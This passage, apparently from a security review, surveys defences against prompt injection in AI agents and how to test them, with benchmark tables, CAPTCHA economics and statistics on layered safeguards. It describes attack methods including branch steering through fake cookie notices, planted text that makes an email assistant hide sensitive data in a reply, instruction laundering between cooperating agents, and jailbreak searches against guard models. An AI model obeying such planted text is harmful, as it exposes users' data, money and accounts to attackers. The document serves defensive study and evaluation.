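CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program, a property that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The text can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs, for example if the program sends a reminder only when a bill is overdue. CaMeL also checks every tool call against the policy. It doesn't guarantee that a summary is accurate, or that a permitted email says what the user wanted.

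The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the interpreter labels values correctly. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby, Gordon and Sands found in 2026 that the interpreter sometimes mislabels them. Suppose a program sets *approved* to "yes" and changes it to "no" if an email raises an objection. If the email raises none, *approved* stays "yes" and keeps its "trusted" label, even though its value now depends on the email. Developers can fix this kind of error in the interpreter, but until they do, an attacker may be able to exploit it.

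### The price in lost tasks

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested CaMeL and nine other safeguards against an adaptive attacker. For each target, a language model wrote a planted text and revised it over six rounds, based on how many times it had worked. The tests used 57 user tasks and 389 task-attack pairs from AgentDojo's banking, chat and travel environments.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Adaptive attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
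|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but it cut the average share of completed tasks from 73 to 37 percent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share fell by 30 points, even though attacks seldom worked without CaMeL. The tradeoff might have looked better against a stronger attacker, since this one had only six rounds.

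The loss depended heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed as many travel tasks with CaMeL as without it. In the chat environment, GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate fell from 95 to 43 percent and Claude's from 95 to 24 percent. Of the 20 travel requests, 13 contained all the information the agent needed, while all 21 chat requests required it to look something up in outside material. CaMeL's planner can't see that material, so it has to guess what it will look like.

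Stronger models seem to be better at guessing in advance which steps a task will need. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with all policies switched off, so any losses came from CaMeL's fixed program alone. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 points across the five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many failures happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result, at which point an ordinary agent would have added the step.

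CaMeL also uses more compute. In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without protection. *ToolFence* attributes CaMeL's slowness to the length of its programs, the extra calls to the reader, and the need to rewrite programs that fail.

### When the plan has to depend on the reading

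Some requests, like the earlier one to do everything on a to-do list, leave the choice of action to text written by someone else. A planner can't write the program for such a request without reading the list. Ma and colleagues call these requests action-open and found them the easiest to attack. On GPT-4o-mini without a safeguard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 79 percent of action-open cases and 32 percent of cases where the user had specified everything. They also found that PIGuard, a filter that stopped every fixed attack on this model, let through 54 percent of the adaptive attacks on action-open requests.

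Safeguards that restrict the agent's actions kept the rate at or below 11 percent. However, on many of these requests, two of them did so by allowing only read-only tools, so an agent asked to carry out a to-do list could do little more than read it. The sample was also small, with four such requests and 24 attack cases.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant should very rarely need to choose its actions from untrusted text, but one of their example requests is to reply to a message with the information its sender wants. The planner can fix the steps in advance (read the message, search the mailbox, reply), but the message determines what the assistant searches for. If the sender is the attacker, hidden text can make the assistant look for something sensitive and encode it in the reply as invisible characters. A policy that checks only recipients will allow the reply,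 because the user chose to answer the sender.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The planner has to write the whole program before the agent looks at the screen, so it includes branches for whatever might happen, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. Programs for computer use average 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about five calls for AgentDojo, and about half of each computer-use program consists of branches that a given run never uses. The resulting agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a collection of tasks in real desktop applications.

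### Harm through permitted steps

An attacker who can't add a step can still misuse one that the planner wrote. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The planner's program had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. They call this attack "branch steering". CaMeL's policies offer little protection against it. A policy can check an action like "send this file to this address", but "click at this point on the screen" doesn't show what the click will do.

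Foerster and colleagues also tried two added safeguards, one that compared the screen with the page's code and another that used a second model to confirm each click. They designed attacks against both, including an advertisement with slightly altered pixels that made the screen-reading model return plausible but wrong coordinates. This is an adversarial example, so the system shares a weakness of image classifiers that it was meant to avoid. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a system that attaches constraints to the branches, with permissions that expire when the agent moves to another branch.

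False information is even harder to restrict. A planted sentence can make the reader falsely report that a supplier has cancelled a contract. If the user only asked for a summary, the agent takes no forbidden action and no policy applies, but the user may act on the summary. Errors that no attacker caused get through the same way. In the maintenance tests, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the program continued as normal.

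### Agents that instruct other agents

A guarantee for one agent may not hold for several working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked the first, a coordinator, to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. The second agent fetched the applicants' data from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator never read the instruction. It put the summary into a message to the third agent, which handled notifications. That agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a program that sent the summary to both Julie and the outside address.

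Each agent had followed its own program exactly. The hostile text had changed from data to instruction when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that under mild assumptions, any system of this kind with at least two agents and one untrusted source has this flaw. Their remedy gives the agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction channel.

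On AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 36.1 percent of 949 tests without protection and in 0.5 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately. With the two channels, none succeeded. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, so the zero is weak evidence by itself. The argument that hostile text never reaches a planner is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of attacks.

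### Simpler designs

Many agents don't need a program written for each request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns. CaMeL combines two of them, the separate reader and the written program, and the other four are easier to build.

| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in material the model never reads |
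| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside material | Change the details, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's wording before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

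For example, a user might want to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model checks whether each file is an invoice. An attacker who plants a malicious file can get that file sent to the accounts department, as they could by writing a real invoice, but they can't make the agent send anything else.

A fixed plan protects much less if its tools are powerful. For example, an assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files can still move confidential documents to a public network drive if planted text can choose the files and the destination.

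Under Meta's Rule of Two, which is simpler still, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision or start a new session with nothing carried over. In one of Meta's examples, a research assistant may visit any website and fill in forms, but only in an isolated browser without the user's logins. In another, a coding agent may access and change company systems, but reads only material from trusted authors.

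The rule is easy to apply at the design stage and requires no new software, but it is coarse. Supervision usually means approval requests, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm them blindly, in which case the agent has all three properties again. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers. Meta expects some of the most popular uses, such as an agent that works in the background, to be hard to fit within the rule.

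### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can use only the files and connections it has been given. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for an agent that writes code to analyse a company's database. The sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful, because the analysis needs no other connections. A hijacked program inside it can't contact the attacker's server or alter the company's live systems. But the program can still put confidential data into a chart or answer, because it is meant to produce charts and answers.

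Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give an agent access to other systems. An agent that logs in as the user can do everything the user can, which is usually far more than the task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. A calendar credential might let an agent delete meetings when the user only wanted to know about tomorrow's. A narrower credential would let it read the calendar and nothing else. A shop can also limit its customer service chatbot to the orders of the customer who has logged in, so that no wording can make it cancel somebody else's order.

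These limits apply the standard principle of least privilege, but they can't be narrower than the task requires. An agent that answers email needs a credential that can send it, so the sandbox has to allow outgoing email.

### A proof about actions and a measurement of text

Shkolnikov's *Composable Trust for Language Models* shows most clearly how restricting actions differs from restricting text. It ranks an agent's sources by trust, from the operator's instructions down through the user's request, documents, and web pages. Anything derived from several sources gets the rank of the least trusted. A small program outside the model uses the highest-ranked source to choose the operation, and permits an outside action only if the sources that control it rank high enough. The model can't influence either decision, so the limit would hold even if its developer had secretly trained it to help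 the attacker.

Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 combinations in a finite version of this scheme and found none in which a low-ranked source could change the operation or authorise an action. A further proof extends the result to inputs of any depth. Attackers driven by another language model, some with detailed knowledge of the system's prompts, made 12 attempts to authorise an action, and all failed. Twelve failures would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 22 percent, so the proof is a stronger reason for confidence in the scheme than these tests.

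Text was less secure. Before answering, the system has the model rewrite documents and web pages as plain facts, with any commands removed. This raised the share of fixed attacks that failed to alter the answer from 27 to 94 percent. Adaptive attacks failed 87 percent of the time, whether attackers knew the system's design or saw only its answers, with 30 scenarios for each type of attacker. The successful attacks made the model, for example, translate its answer or write it as a haiku.

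Unlike a haiku, a false fact might do harm. When Shkolnikov planted plausible false statements in the material, the system kept them out of 82 percent of its answers, compared with 67 percent without protection. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. All these results come from one researcher and one 26-billion-parameter model.

### Somebody has to write the policies

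A built-in limit enforces whatever policy its owner writes, including a bad one. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample payment policy under which neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. It would stop an attack that Ma and colleagues used against PIGuard, in which a bill listed the attacker's account as the new payment account. It would also stop the agent from paying honest bills using the details printed on them. If the owner lets bills name the account, the attack works again. A list of accounts the user has paid before would allow most regular bills, but the user would still have to approve each new payee.

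CaMeL's policies also check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, analyses all the paths through a program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets that path as feedback and tries again. The analysis simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

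Users can also undo a limit by granting every permission. If someone lets every contact read every file, their CaMeL policy never blocks a recipient who is on the contact list. People who write standing rules that allow any Python program will probably write policies like this too, especially if the limits interrupt them often.

### Adding limits to an agent already in use

The owner of a working agent can remove a tool, issue a narrower credential or move the agent into a sandbox without changing the model. For example, Anthropic removed its chat assistant's ability to follow certain links.

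CaMeL also works with existing models, but it replaces the way the agent operates. An ordinary agent reads a tool's output and then decides what to do. CaMeL's planner must write code for that output before it exists, so someone has to document the exact format of every tool's results. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time job for a developer. Policies take more work because they differ between environments. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer set of tasks in shopping, coding and daily life, because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each environment. They cite earlier tests on AgentDyn in which no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL also completed no tasks.

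Progent, another safeguard they tested, has a language model write the policies from the user's request. It lowered task completion by 4 to 11 points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn completion fell from 47 to 7 percent with GPT-4o-mini and from 37 to 2 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

ROPE, a narrower limit, did better. It tracks only the sensitive details of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, and blocks the call if they come from untrusted material instead of the user. On AgentDyn, it cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59 to 3 percent with GPT-4o-mini and from 51 to 1 percent with Gemini. Task completion fell from 47 to 43 percent with GPT-4o-mini and from 37 to 25 percent with Gemini. Some of the researchers who built AutoDojo also designed ROPE, and nobody outside the group has yet reported an attempt to break ROPE.

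## When is an added safeguard worth having, and how should it be tested?

Even ROPE let a few adaptive attacks through, and most filters let through far more. A leaky safeguard can still be worth having if breaking it costs more than the attack earns. An attacker who keeps trying until something works pays, on average,

cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success per attempt

If an attempt costs 10 cents and one in 500 succeeds, each success costs $50 on average. That deters someone who would earn $20 from a success, but not someone who would earn $1,000. Some attacks also have a large fixed cost, such as that of writing a program, which the attacker has to recover before the safeguard's owner fixes the vulnerability.

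### The price of a CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, that is meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Websites use CAPTCHAs on sign-up forms to prevent anyone from opening thousands of accounts automatically. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, measured the cost of getting past them by buying answers from eight companies that paid people to solve them. The companies charged $1 to $20 per 1,000 answers. Answers took a median of 14 seconds, and most companies got 86 to 89 percent right. Some workers earned as little as 50 cents per 1,000, compared with up to $10 in 2007.

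CAPTCHAs therefore kept out nobody willing to spend a little money, but at $1 per 1,000 solved, they added a tenth of a cent to the cost of each account. A spammer who earns $0.00001 per message, roughly what Storm's pharmacy campaign brought in, has to send 100 messages to recover that. If the mail provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a provider should rely on the CAPTCHA up to the break-even point and only then use more expensive checks, such as a text message to the user's phone.

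Software could solve puzzles more cheaply than people only if website owners left the puzzles unchanged long enough for it to recover its development cost. The owner of one solving company had tried software and called it "a big waste of time". Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30 percent of puzzles. Compared with paying workers 50 cents per 1,000 correct answers, it would pay for itself only after 20 million correct answers, or more than 65 million attempts. When a program that could solve reCaptcha, a popular CAPTCHA service, became public in December 2009, reCaptcha changed its puzzles within about six weeks. To pay for itself in that time, the $10,000 program would have had to attempt about 1.6 million puzzles a day, while the whole human-solving industry could handle roughly a million.

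In most contests of this kind, the attacker invents new variants and the defender has the harder task of recognising them. CAPTCHAs reversed these roles, so the attacker had to recognise variants that the defender invented.

### What AI solvers changed

A general-purpose AI model doesn't need a new program for each kind of puzzle, so changing the puzzle is now less effective. At first, however, AI solvers were expensive. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that Halligan, a solver built on GPT-4o, solved 60.7 percent of puzzles across 26 kinds for $2.40 per 100. *COGNITION* (2025) found that AI models could solve many kinds for less than 10 cents per success, while six harder kinds cost ten to a hundred times more.

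The table shows how many messages a spammer would have to send to recover the cost of one CAPTCHA, again at $0.00001 per message.

| Solver | Cost per 1,000 solved | Messages to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest human service, 2010 | $1 | 100 |
| Most expensive human service, 2010 | $20 | 2,000 |
| Halligan | $24 | 2,400 |
| AI models on the easier kinds (*COGNITION*) | under $100 | under 10,000 |

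On these figures, a spammer had no reason to switch from people to AI. That has changed for Google's reCAPTCHA, the most common CAPTCHA. *Robot Visions* (2026) describes a solver that passed 92.6 percent of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions, at what the paper calls zero cost. It also shows that someone with no technical skill can get past reCAPTCHA by instructing an ordinary AI assistant in plain language.

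Other puzzles are still harder for AI than for people. People solved 93.3 percent of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), while the best AI result on them in *CaptchaAgent* (2026) was 46.8 percent. That solver used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, so newer models may do much better. Training a model specifically to solve CAPTCHAs also helps. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), it raised an open-weight model's success rate from 39.3 to 84.2 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for GPT-5.4 without such training. An unusual puzzle can therefore still delay AI solvers for some time, but a familiar one now mostly inconveniences a website's human visitors.

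### Do real attackers use research methods?

To estimate what an attack costs, a defender has to know which methods criminals would choose. At a research seminar in 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. They also examined phishing websites that a security company's detector could not classify with confidence. There were about 9,000 such sites in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. When the researchers looked more closely at some of the others, they found tricks known for decades.

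Apruzzese and colleagues also found that researchers seldom measured how much money or effort attacks took. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort. Researchers usually counted queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winning team submitted last, so the attack with fewer queries may have taken more work. Both teams relied on their knowledge of the field.

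The evidence on whether real attackers use gradients has hardly changed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detectors, repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and isn't independent confirmation. Incident databases may also miss successful evasions. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can do without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best.

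Newer evidence on prompt injection comes from Google, which reported in April 2026 on a search for planted instructions in a public web archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google saw no significant use of the advanced attack texts that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The search began with familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", so it would have missed better-disguised attacks, and the archive excludes most social media.

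The sceptics therefore still seem to be right about most attackers, but their argument is less reassuring for language models than for image classifiers. The best attacks on language models are often written in ordinary language and need no gradients, and the phishing kit TheMailer already automates the cycle of testing and rewriting. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't prove the claim in their title, but their practical advice doesn't depend on it. They argue that a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers is still valuable because those attackers are more common.

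### What a second layer adds

Suppose that two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10 percent do, and the second filter adds nothing except cost and perhaps false positives. In general,

share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each filter misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For these two filters, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 percent.

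The formula assumes that both filters see the same attacks, but an adaptive adversary writes new ones for the combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, therefore attacked combinations directly. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model with weak safety training, and tried to get it to comply with 100 harmful requests. They used an automated search that had information about the safeguards and framed each request with a combination of ready-made sentences. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74 percent of the time. A guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts and answers, cut this to 3 percent. The other six safeguards left it between 65 and 75 percent.

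The table compares the attack success rate against each combination of safeguards with a predicted rate. The prediction is the share of requests on which the search had succeeded against every safeguard in the combination when each was tested separately.

| Combination | Strongest member alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters for unusual text | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes of the model's internal signals | 73% | 67% | 75% |
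| A probe and a protective prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| A filter for unusual text and a vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All six without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

No pair of safeguards did better than the stronger safeguard alone. Combining the six weaker safeguards gave less than half the improvement expected from testing each one separately. When all seven were combined, the guard model accounted for almost all of the improvement.

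The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but that doesn't show they had the same weaknesses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack twice with no safeguard at all, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.03 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the overlap arose because the attack succeeded more easily on some harmful requests than on others. Two filters that work differently therefore won't necessarily make independent errors.

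Combining safeguards can also block more harmless prompts than separate tests predict. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. Together they refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused, because some safeguards changed the prompt or the answer before others checked it. The harmless prompts were written to match the harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but separate tests would still underestimate how many.

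A layer protects only the requests that reach it. Bayoumi and colleagues first built their layered defence with a classifier that decided which requests needed protection. It passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73 percent of successful attacks. They then removed the classifier and protected every request. The lightweight first check in Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers carries a similar risk, since the larger classifier doesn't receive the harmful requests that the first check misses.

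### Limiting what an attacker can try and learn

A safeguard's owner can make attacks harder without improving the filter. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, the first of which block high-volume probing. The final verdict combines several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made the difference. This hinders a search like Lowd and Meek's, in which every test message depends on the answer to the last. It does much less against plain repetition, which was enough for most of the successful attacks on Bayoumi and colleagues' layered safeguard. It also leaves honest users unable to correct a mistake when their messages disappear without explanation.

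Rate limits and bans hinder repeated attempts, but how much they help depends on the price of a new account. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the service closes an account after ten failures, an attacker needs about 100 accounts per success. Motoyama and colleagues report that Gmail accounts once sold for $8 per 1,000 on the underground market, so 100 accounts cost 80 cents. After Google began requiring text-message verification for suspicious sign-ups, accounts became hard to buy at any price. At $5 each, 100 accounts would cost $500.

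Bans can also limit attackers whose tools are inaccurate. In 2010, many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven failed CAPTCHAs. This hindered software that usually failed, but not people paid to solve them. These limits do little against someone who plants text for a stranger's AI agent to read, since that attacker may not need an account with the agent's operator.

Fast repair shortens the time in which an attacker can profit. Some well-run websites kept a replacement CAPTCHA ready and watched for a change in the overall share of correct answers, which suggested that someone was solving the CAPTCHA with software. Repair is much less useful if nobody notices the attack or the fix takes months to reach users, as with the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome.

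Secrecy can also delay attackers, especially if the secret is as easy to replace as the key in Kerckhoffs' principle. A replacement CAPTCHA is that easy to replace, because a leak costs the website only one puzzle. The general design of a filter is harder to replace, but hiding it can still slow an attacker down, as it did in the tests of MELON.

An owner can keep a safeguard's details private if the safeguard has passed tests by people who know those details. However, secrecy makes outside testing harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies often update their models without announcing it, so researchers cannot tell whether a change in results comes from a better attack or a different model.

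### How to test a safeguard

Researchers worked out most of the rules for adaptive testing while working on image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advised people who propose a defence to state exactly what an attacker may know and do, and then to attack their own defence with that knowledge. Many tests of language model safeguards still fall short of this. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated optimisation, while defences and benchmarks relied mainly on hand-written templates.

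The choice of attack can completely change the result. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's filters blocked every prompt that ended in a particular string of machine-generated text, but none of 100 prompts written in fluent sentences. A good result against one strong attack isn't enough. When they replaced their first attacker, a search, with a language model that rewrote its own prompts, the share of attacks that got past the guard model rose from 3 to 19 percent. The language model made about 24 attempts per request and the search about 720, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. The guard model flagged the search's framing sentences as a trick, but the language model made the request itself look harmless.

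Testers should therefore use several kinds of attack, aim them at the complete system, and design new ones for it. Reusing attacks that worked on another system is a poor substitute. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a Qwen model with a safeguard and replayed them once against Llama with the same safeguard, and only 7 percent worked.

A test report should plot attack success against the number of attempts. The attack success rate against AttriGuard didn't change between 200 and 500 attempts, while the rate against MELON kept rising. A flat curve suggests that more of the same attack won't help the attacker, and a rising one means that the test stopped too early. The horizontal axis can also show dollars or hours of expert work, as in AISI's measurements of the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Some adaptive tests need only modest hardware. Bayoumi and colleagues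 ran all eight of theirs in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, with a second small card for the judge.

Some of the testers should be people. Rando and colleagues note that automated attacks on language models often produce gibberish, while people use role-play, long conversations and persuasion. People should also check the scoring, because a language model acting as judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. If a safeguard filters outputs with the same judge that scores it, it will score perfectly, because it has already removed everything the judge would count as harmful.

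Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge model refused to score 240 of about 8,000 answers, and a second model rated 167 of those 240 as harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have made the safeguards look better than they were.

Evaluations should report false positives alongside the attack success rate, since a filter that blocks everything stops every attack. On Qwen, Bayoumi and colleagues' self-reminder reduced attack success by 11.7 points for each percentage point of extra false refusals. The layered version reduced it by only 2.9 points for each. It was still the stronger safeguard, but its extra protection came with more false refusals.

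The harmless material in the test also has to resemble what the safeguard will handle in use. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their probes to block 1 percent of a collection of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26 percent of the harmless prompts in their main test.

### What "no evasions" can hide

A safeguard's success rate can mislead even when every count is correct, because the safeguard may have had nothing to do in many of the trials. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) describes a system that tries to detect when an AI agent has obeyed planted text. The system adds fake tools and fake passwords that no honest task requires, and it checks details such as account numbers against a list of approved values. The paper reports no evasions in 1,728 adaptive attempts on commercial models.

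The results table shows something different. The 1,728 attempts were the total planned for all four models, two of which weren't commercial. An attack could evade detection only if it first hijacked the agent, and most failed to do that.

| Model | Runs | Attacks that succeeded | Successful attacks that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 429 | 0 | none possible |
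| Llama 3.3 70B | 432 | 17 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 432 | 24 | 2 |

No attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded, so the claim about evasion on commercial models rests entirely on 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini. On the two open-weight models, 7 of 41 successful attacks (17 percent) evaded detection.

By the rule of three, 43 detections in a row put the true evasion rate below about 7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no evasions in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so any higher rate would probably have produced at least one evasion. Wrongly setting n to all 1,728 runs would give a limit of 0.17 percent, about 40 times lower.

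Even 7 percent is too optimistic, because the trials weren't independent. Rassul and Rashid ran each of 48 attacks three times in each of three languages, so the 43 successes could have come from as few as five attacks. The calculation also applies only to attacks like those tested, and an adaptive adversary would look for one that the test left out. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that one obvious candidate, an attack using only approved tools and approved recipients, would pass every check.

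The adaptive attacks also seem to have been weak. In the main test, where attacks weren't designed to evade AgentShield, it missed 12 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, or 9 percent. Attacks designed to evade it should have done so at least as often. Even at the same rate, the chance of AgentShield detecting 43 in a row would have been only about 1.5 percent. The adaptive attacks were written by hand in advance, so none could improve after a failure.

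The same calculation applies to false alarms. AgentShield raised none in 485 normal runs, which puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at about 0.6 percent. But these runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each, and if repeats of a task always gave the same result, the limit would be about 3 percent.

AgentShield may still be worth using even if it misses one hijacking in ten, because it needs no extra calls to a language model and adds less than 1 percent to the running time. The two gaps that allowed the seven evasions, extra spaces in account numbers and an unchecked password field, are also easy to fix.

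Showing that a safeguard misses fewer than 1 percent of the attacks that succeed against the model would take about 300 independent successful attacks, all of them caught. If 10 percent of attacks succeed, as with GPT-4o-mini, testers would need to try about 3,000 different attacks. They can reach 300 with fewer attempts by putting the safeguard around a model that is easier to hijack, much as Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly trained model so that more attacks would succeed.
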